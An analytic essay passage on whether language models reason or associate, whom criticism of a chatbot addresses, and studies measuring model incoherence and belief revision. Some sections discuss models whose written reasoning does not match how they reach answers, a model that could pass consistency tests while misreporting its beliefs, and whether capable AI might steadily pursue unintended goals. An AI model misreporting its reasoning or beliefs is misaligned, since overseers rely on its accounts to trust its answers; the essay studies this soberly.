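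They distinguish association from inference by what can change it. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it for years. If she learns that the dish had been poisoned and that the fish itself was harmless, she will still feel sick. Psychologists can weaken such a link by extinction, which means presenting one thing repeatedly without the other, as when a dog hears a bell many times and gets no food. They can also use counterconditioning, which attaches a new reward or punishment. But an argument will not break it. The association argument applies this to models:

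1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between mental states, and reasons cannot, then the transition is probably associative.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's mental transitions.
3. So these transitions, if there are any, are probably associative.

To support the second premise, Gottlieb and colleagues consider the ways of changing a model's behaviour. They regard further pre-training as extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously", but after training on enough ordinary text, "peacefully" becomes more likely. They regard fine-tuning as counterconditioning, because raters can give low scores to an answer such as "That's a stupid question" until the model no longer produces it. They compare changing the temperature to putting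 electrodes in someone's brain, because it does not act on any particular transition. The remaining method is conversation, and they deny that it changes a model by reasons.

The first premise has a problem even apart from conversation. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained on short computer programs. A program might set *a* to 5, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, and the network had to give the value of *c*. It began with shallow shortcuts but eventually learned a general method of following the chain, which worked for any letters and numbers. Training changed the network's transitions between states by adjusting its weights in the way that Gottlieb and colleagues call extinction. Yet the network learned something much more like a rule than an association. So the fact that only training can change a transition does not show that the transition is associative.

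Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that a rule inside a network does not show that the *model* makes inferences. Our visual system makes something like inferences when it works out how far away things are, but we do not infer anything when we simply see them. This caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to associations, so it does not support the claim that the model associates.

### What happens when a user gives a counterexample?

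Suppose a chatbot outputs that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because a country's largest city is its capital. The user objects that Washington is the capital of the United States although New York is larger. The chatbot then outputs that its rule was wrong and that it needs another way to identify Turkey's capital. The user seems to have changed the chatbot's conclusion by giving it a reason, which does not happen with the smell of lutefisk.

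Gottlieb and colleagues accept that models can pick up new patterns during a conversation. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5, and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. They even grant that this looks more like learning a rule than forming an association. But they argue that nothing a user types can be a model's motivating reason:

- A consideration can be someone's motivating reason only if she believes it.
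- A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights.
- Conversation does not change the weights.
- So a model cannot come to believe what a user tells it, and cannot act on it as a reason.

The claim that beliefs are in the weights is the weak point in the argument. It is plausible for lasting beliefs, such as a belief about where Paris is, which the model brings to every conversation. But Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgements as thoughts. Some people with amnesia cannot form lasting memories of a conversation, yet during it they can judge that an objection is correct and withdraw what they said. The network's calculations also depend on everything in the conversation so far, so a user's objection could have a similar temporary effect on them.

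We can measure this effect with Hofweber and colleagues' own definition of credence. If we ask the model about Ankara at the end of the conversation, it may give "yes" and "no" different probabilities than it did at the start, although its weights are the same. This suggests that Hofweber and colleagues conclude too hastily that present models cannot revise their beliefs in response to evidence, and that beliefs change only when developers fine-tune or edit the model. They do not consider that a model's beliefs might change during a conversation.

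None of this shows that a model withdraws its rule *because* the counterexample refutes it. It might withdraw anything that a user challenges. To find out, we could try three things:

- Give an irrelevant objection in the same confident tone, for example that Washington is named after a president. A model that responds to reasons should keep its rule.
- Ask about other answers that relied on the rule. If the chatbot had also given Toronto as the capital of Canada, it should withdraw that too.
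- Ask about answers that did not rely on the rule. If it had identified Paris from an encyclopedia entry that the user supplied, it should keep that answer.

Passing such tests on many subjects would be good evidence that reasons can change a model's conclusions. A model that changed its conclusion after both objections would be responding merely to being contradicted.

Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether a user's message might change a model by directing its attention to some words more than others. They reply that we can assess the rationality of attention only when an inference controls it, so we would already have to know whether the model makes inferences. But we find out whether people make inferences by talking to them and seeing whether they change their minds in the right places. If this reply ruled out all evidence from conversation, it would rule out that evidence too.

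### Models trained to reason

Many recent models are further trained to write out a series of steps before answering. Millière and Buckner report that these models do better on reasoning tasks and can solve problems that require many sequential steps, which a network cannot solve in a single pass.

A model's weights don't change while it writes its steps, so the argument about motivating reasons implies that it cannot believe its own intermediate results or act on them. This makes the argument seem even less plausible. If a model writes that New York is larger than Washington, and this sentence leads it to reject the rule about largest cities, the sentence plays much the same role as a line in a person's written proof.

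But the steps a model writes out may not explain its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Some models even performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. The steps may only make the answer look sensible, like the reasons of the man who says he runs for his health but really runs to impress his neighbour.

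An experimenter could test whether a written step helped produce the answer by altering the step and letting the model continue. If changing the size of New York changes the answer in the way the argument implies, the step contributed to it. If the answer stays the same whatever the steps contain, we should not treat them as the model's reasons. Models trained to reason therefore give us more to investigate, but we cannot assume that the steps they write are the ones they use to reach their answers.

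This training may also support Hofweber and colleagues' view. Rewarding a model for solving problems with checkable answers, such as long sums, connects it with the truth more directly than rewarding it for saying what raters happen to believe.

### When is a non-rational explanation better?

In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare people who study language models with social scientists who study other cultures. Both meet behaviour that is impressive in many ways but sometimes looks irrational. An anthropologist who hears people assert something that seems obviously false can suppose that she has mistranslated them, that they know something she doesn't, or that they are wrong. Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists have developed for such cases, and argue that these can help us decide when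 to stop looking for a model's reasons and explain its behaviour in non-rational terms.

On a pragmatic approach, the choice of explanation depends partly on its purpose, while a pluralist approach allows different kinds of explanation for different pieces of behaviour. Suppose that a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word. The network receives the word as one or two tokens, so it may have no direct access to the letters. If it makes the same sort of mistake with other words that form a single token, and does better when the user puts spaces between the letters, then the tokens explain the mistake better than a false belief about spelling would. Dennett would say that we have moved from the intentional stance to the design stance.

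The case would be different if the chatbot gave Istanbul as the capital of Turkey and Toronto as the capital of Canada. We could explain both answers by the rule about largest cities, predict that it will also name Sydney for Australia or Shanghai for China, and try to correct it with a counterexample. An explanation by reasons is useful here because it groups the errors correctly and suggests what to say to the chatbot.

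We therefore have reason to prefer a non-rational explanation when an answer changes with features of the question that are irrelevant to what is true, such as its layout, but stays the same when the relevant facts change. This does not show that the model is entirely arational, since some of its other errors may be failures of reasoning. Sensitivity to layout is also a matter of degree, since it affects people's answers too.

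The pragmatic approach can do more harm when applied to people than to language models. An anthropologist who wrongly decides that her hosts have no reasons for what they do may treat them as less capable than they are. A developer who treats a chatbot's bad reasoning as a fault in its tokens may only waste time on the wrong repair, at least if the chatbot has no interests of its own.

### Whom would criticism address?

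"You should not have concluded that" is a complaint to whoever drew the conclusion. With a chatbot, it is unclear who or what that is. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes a language model from the larger system that contains it, and warns that fluent language tempts us to see such systems as more human than they are. We can distinguish at least four candidates:

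- the model, meaning the network with its fixed weights;
- one conversation, in which a copy of the network works on a particular exchange;
- the character that the conversation presents, such as a helpful assistant;
- the developer.

A single model may take part in thousands of conversations at once. If it answers "Ankara" to one user and "Istanbul" to another, it may not have two conflicting beliefs in the way the traveller does, since the two conversations may contain different information. Similarly, the forecasters' average estimates broke the conjunction rule, but no single forecaster need have been incoherent. A user also can't persuade the underlying model, since nothing they type changes its weights. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that conversation cannot change a model by reasons, but they mostly mean the underlying model and mention its many instances only in a note. Their argument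 is much less convincing when applied to a single conversation.

A conversation can contain a mistake, the objection to it and the correction. If the conversation passes the tests above, asking "Are you sure?" has a point, as it does when a father asks his four-year-old about the juice. But the correction disappears when the conversation ends, and the next one may follow the same bad rule. The conversation also did nothing to acquire the rule, so we could hardly criticise it for past carelessness.

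The character a chatbot plays matters for deciding which of its outputs count as assertions. If a chatbot asserts that the earth is round and then, when a user asks it to play a believer in a flat earth, says that the earth is flat, it has not contradicted itself, any more than an actor does who plays two parts. But although the character appears to be what speaks, it is not something beyond the network that could respond to us. If the helpful assistant apologises, we learn how the network continues a conversation in which someone has complained to a helpful assistant. We learn more by checking whether the later answers are better.

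Developers are people, or organisations of people, so we can criticise them for their choice of training text, the answers they rewarded, or their failure to act on reports of errors. But if a chatbot says that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, its developers did not make that inference, and they probably know it is false. Criticising them is like complaining to a hospital that left a doctor without rest before the doctor got a dose wrong. In that case, we could also ask the doctor to correct the dose. Whether the chatbot is also someone we can ask for a correction depends on what it can do with an objection.

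Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system can itself be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms, including norms of rationality. On this account, a system has such a commitment if and only if it can keep performing as well as its limited resources allow by changing itself appropriately. We could look for this by seeing, for example, whether a system checks its work more carefully where it has gone wrong before. A chatbot that starts every conversation from the same weights, with no record of earlier ones, could do this only within a single conversation.

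It therefore makes sense for a user to direct the objection that Washington is smaller than New York to the conversation, provided that the objection itself, and not merely the user's displeasure, changes the answer. If a later conversation relies on the same rule, the complaint should go to the developer.

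## How incoherent are language models, and what explains it?

A chatbot that contradicts itself about a train's departure time may have made a single mistake, or it may contradict itself all the time. Researchers have begun to measure how often language models give conflicting answers. The best models of 2026 do well on some of these tests. But the tests measure different things, and a bad score doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasoned badly.

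### Revising conclusions

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her train leaves at five from platform 2 and that the station café closes at six. She then says the train actually leaves at six. The chatbot should replace the old departure time with the new one, without changing the platform or the café's closing time.

*AGM-Bench* tests whether models do this in 2,400 artificial scenarios. Its standard is the AGM theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. When a perfectly rational person learns something new, the theory requires that:

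- (success) she believes the new claim afterwards;
- (consistency) her beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the new claim contradicts itself;
- (inclusion) she adds nothing except the new claim and what follows from it together with her old beliefs;
- (vacuity) she gives up nothing if the new claim fits her old beliefs;
- (extensionality) the wording of the new claim makes no difference.

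The benchmark also requires unrelated beliefs to stay the same. All seven models usually accepted the new claim and avoided contradictions, but they regularly changed more beliefs than they needed to. When they had to revise several times in a row, they kept claims that the new information had overturned and dropped claims that it did not affect. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but got worse faster over several in a row. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

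AGM is also a debatable standard for a chatbot. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) cautions that the theory describes ideally rational revision, so some real cases may not fit it. The requirement of success is a problem because users sometimes say false things. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a chatbot may keep its beliefs more truthful and coherent by doubting what a user tells it.

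According to *Belief Revision*, a critique of AGM, the theory also has difficulty with repeated revision, because it determines what someone believes after a revision but not which of her new beliefs she would give up first. If the user withdraws the six o'clock departure as well, AGM does not determine whether the chatbot should return to five o'clock or have no opinion. *AGM-Bench* therefore adds rules for such cases, though a chatbot that keeps planning for six is wrong whichever rules we choose.

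### Giving evidence the right weight

Reasoners should also change their minds by the right amount. Suppose we think someone's favourite author is twice as likely to be Shakespeare as Austen. She then says she prefers reading social observers. If Austen's admirers are four times as likely to say this as Shakespeare's, then by Bayes' theorem, we should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by four, from 1:2 to 2:1.

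Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models with examples like this one in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They used the probabilities a model gave to each author's name before and after the remark, and to the remark after each name. From these they calculated how far the log odds should have moved and how far they did. The model's Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 comparisons. A small GPT-2 model scored 0.48, and a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion weights scored 0.74. Larger models scored higher in almost every family.

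A model can have a high coefficient and still move by the wrong amount. Every model moved too little, and for the larger Qwen model the line of best fit was only about half as steep as it should have been. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should on the logarithmic scale would have a perfect coefficient of 1, but after the remark about social observers it would only double the odds on Austen and so assign the two authors equal probability.

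*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to games and calls it a measure of self-consistency. A model that treats an empty platform as near proof of a cancellation scores well if it then becomes almost certain that the train is cancelled.

Imran and colleagues tested only pre-trained models, which have no beliefs according to Hofweber and colleagues. Even a perfect predictor of text might not score 1, because the method compares texts that name the author first with texts that make the remark first, and people need not write both kinds equally often. The study therefore shows that the probabilities in larger networks are more coherent, but it is weak evidence about how rationally chatbots respond to what users tell them.

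### Stated probabilities and choices

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. They described patients to DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout, and GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings. In one conversation they asked how likely the patient was to have a certain condition, and in another they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children.

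If a model bases its diagnosis on the probability of illness it states, the diagnosis should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a probability of 0.3, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 20 patients, of whom 15 have it, while only 15 of the other 80 do. The patients it diagnosed are ill more often than the rest, even though it gave them all the same probability, so it has used information that it left out of the number it stated.

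A statistical test detected such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, but usually only a little. When Yamin and colleagues used the model's choice as well as its stated probability to predict who was ill, their error fell by an average of 15 per cent for Llama-4 Scout and 5 or 6 per cent for the others. For DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average improvement was not clearly different from zero.

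As the stated probability of illness rises, choices should also shift towards treating the patient as ill. They clearly did in nine combinations, and the only clear failure was when Llama-4 Scout assessed fevers.

Yamin and colleagues did not assume they knew the models' aims, so they faced the problem of Maurice's holidays. If a model could value a diagnosis differently for each patient, some set of values would fit any choices it made. They therefore allowed its values to depend only on what it chose and whether the patient was ill. Even so, a sophisticated enough model could pass the tests while misreporting its beliefs.

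The same models did worse when Yamin and colleagues checked each model's probabilities against one another. If a model estimates that half of a group of patients smoke, and that 40 per cent of the smokers and 10 per cent of the others have a disease, it should estimate that 25 per cent of the whole group have the disease. The models typically strayed much further from the figure implied by their other estimates than a simple statistical program did, and those that had acted most consistently on their probabilities were not reliably better here. So a model can act on its probabilities even if they conflict, just as Ann could bet in line with her credences of 0.6 and 0.5.

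In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5, along with older and weaker ones. They used 500 cases from each of three subjects: kidney disease, social science experiments, and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They then looked for a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, that would predict its answers.

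Such a number worked well for the most capable models. Predictions based on one kind of question ranked a model's answers to the other kind correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways. For example, they told the model to act if the probability *p* was above one third, said that missing a werewolf was twice as bad as a false accusation, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. The bet is worth taking on average if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which also means *p* is above one third. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

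This is good evidence that we can predict what the best models will do in decisions like these by treating them as having beliefs, which is all that Dennett's intentional stance requires. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the number represents a belief.

### Other sources of inconsistency

Even when a model's answers conflict, the cause may be the wording of the questions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that a measure of belief should give the same result when we rephrase a sentence, because we want to know what the model believes about the world. If a chatbot gives a probability of 0.3 that a train "will be late" and 0.5 that it "won't be on time", it may have inconsistent credences, or it may count a train that is two minutes behind as neither late nor on time. Psychologists had to rule out the same kind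 of misunderstanding in the Linda problem.

Sampling can also produce conflicting answers. Suppose a network is asked for a time and gives "five" a probability of 0.7 and "six" a probability of 0.3, and the program picks one at random using those probabilities. Two answers to the same question will then differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of cases, although the network has not changed. The uncertainty may be reasonable if the evidence is mixed, but the answers are at fault for stating a time without expressing any doubt.

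Random differences can grow when a model reasons at length. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two conversations about the same case may therefore reach different conclusions, each consistent with the reasoning before it.

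The prompt may also give the model a role in which mistakes are appropriate. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models such as GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Vicuna tests designed for people, and told them to respond as participants. One test was for the conjunction fallacy. A model that rates "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" may have made the mistake itself, or it may have correctly predicted a participant's answer. An experimenter could check by asking the same model for the correct answer instead. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) argues more generally that models can seem irrational because we judge them by standards other than the goals they were trained for.

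### Training on controlled text

Contradictions in ordinary training text are another possible cause. Hofweber and colleagues proposed an experiment to investigate this, and Hase and colleagues did something close to it. They generated sentences about an imaginary world by combining entries from Wikidata, a public database, with rules of their own. For example, people who had studied at a certain school of architecture were likely, but not certain, to be architects. Some of the sentences were unreliable, but because Hase and colleagues knew how they had generated the text, they could calculate exactly what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from it.

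They trained a model from scratch on these sentences, then adjusted its weights until it gave a new answer to one question, such as where someone had studied. An ideal reasoner who learned the new answer would also reconsider what the person's occupation was. After such edits, the model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal reasoner's.

Contradictions in human writing cannot explain this result, since the model had never read them. But Hase and colleagues warn that when an edit fails to spread to related beliefs, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating authors who disagree. A faulty editing method is a very plausible explanation here. If a surgeon altered only a woman's memory of which school she went to, her beliefs would no longer fit together either. But nobody would have given her a reason to change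 her beliefs about her job, so we should criticise the surgery rather than her reasoning.

### Steady and scattered errors

Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10, and that we ask three models many times. One always answers 14. Another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. The third divides its answers equally between 10 and 14. We can split each model's mean squared error into two parts:

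mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. The variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their average.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 6 or 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 or 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The first two models have the same mean squared error but need different remedies. Averaging many answers from the model that alternates between 6 and 14 gives a result close to 10, but averaging doesn't reduce the error of the model that always answers 14. That steady error suggests that the model follows a wrong rule, whereas scattered errors look more like performance errors.

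Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this distinction to ask how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. Such systems might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or behave erratically and pursue no goal. Hägele and colleagues measure "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first model in the table, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

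Error-incoherence is different from having attitudes that do not fit together. The model that always answers 14 scores 0 even if it also accepts 10 as the answer when we reword the question, and the model that alternates scores 1 even if each of its conversations is coherent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a larger share of their error came from variance.

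Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with at most five million weights, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

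The evidence for variance is good, but the conclusion about goals goes well beyond it. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 1, the model becomes less biased and less erratic, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

A system with a steady aim can also produce scattered results. A thief who robs a different shop each night is hard to predict, but he always wants money. Nor do consistent errors require a goal, since a misprinted timetable gives the same wrong time every day. To find out whether a system has a goal, we would need to know whether its varied actions tend towards the same result, and we can't learn this by measuring how far its answers are from the correct one.

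Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training did not reward seriously wrong goals on the tasks they tested. They say that where training does reward such goals, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. We can therefore learn little from their experiments about the situations in which a system would be most likely to pursue a wrong goal.

### How a model adds two numbers

If a model consistently makes the same error, asking how it reached its answer can mislead us about the wrong rule behind it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate sum, while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add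 the tens.

This description justifies the answer but doesn't explain how the model reached it. The mismatch need not involve deception. The model learned both to add and to describe addition from the same body of text, and nothing forced its descriptions to match how it adds.

The difference would matter if the model made a mistake. Suppose it answered 85. We would think it had failed to carry the 1 if we went by its own description, but if we went by the mechanism, we would suspect that it had the right last digit and a poor estimate of the size. We can test these explanations on 31 plus 54, where there is nothing to carry. A model that fails to carry should get this right, but one with poor estimates might answer 75 or 95.

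An explanation by mechanism can support an explanation by reasons. For example, if researchers found a part of the network that took the 1 from the units and added it to the tens, they would have confirmed that the model carries. The explanation by reasons fails for Claude 3.5 Haiku because the mechanism researchers found does not match the steps the model described.

### Does written reasoning produce the answer?

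The model described its method of addition only after giving the answer. A model trained to reason writes out its steps before the answer, so those steps are more likely to explain it.

Written reasoning can affect a language model's answers. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, which used the same case each time, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different pieces. But this does not show that the meaning of the reasoning caused the effect.

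Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several reasons to doubt that language models reach their answers through the reasoning steps they write. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained a model only on correct steps, and it still sometimes wrote invalid steps before reaching a correct solution. A 2025 study of leading open models found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the models' steps had minimal effect on their answers to mathematical problems.

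Written steps may still contribute to an answer despite these results. The dots may have helped by giving the network more opportunity to calculate, but a sentence may help both in that way and through its content. A step can also have little effect because it is redundant. If someone checks a sum twice, removing either check will not change her answer, although both were real reasoning.

The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that findings about small, open models may not apply to the strongest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a person would. He dismisses a well-known Apple study in which reasoning models failed completely on some fairly simple problems, and says that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have the flaw that caused this. But his reply is about whether models solve problems, not whether their written steps explain the solutions. Outsiders cannot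 easily check the explanations because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning.

### Criticism or repair

It makes sense to criticise the reasoning in a conversation if the error occurred there and an objection can correct it for the right reason. The failures in *AGM-Bench* are the best candidates for such criticism. Suppose a chatbot keeps planning for a departure time that the user has withdrawn, and she reminds it of the change. If it then revises only the plans that depended on that time and keeps its belief about the departure platform, her criticism has worked as it would with a person. If it also starts to doubt the platform, it needs better training.

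Yamin and colleagues obtained probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, so neither conversation contained the conflict. Their results give developers an inconsistency to fix. But a doctor could put both answers into one conversation and ask the model to reconcile them. If the model kept both the low probability and the confident diagnosis, and couldn't cite any difference in what was at stake, she could fairly object to its reasoning.

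Errors that come only from sampling need fixing, for example by averaging several answers or training the model to express its uncertainty. When a user points out such an error, the next answer may be right only because the model sampled again. To tell whether the objection helped, we would have to compare its effect with that of a neutral request to answer again.

An invalid step in a model's written reasoning deserves criticism if its content helped to produce the answer. If it did not, correcting the step improves only the explanation. The user still has grounds for complaint, since she may have relied on that explanation to decide whether to trust the answer, but the complaint should go to the developer.
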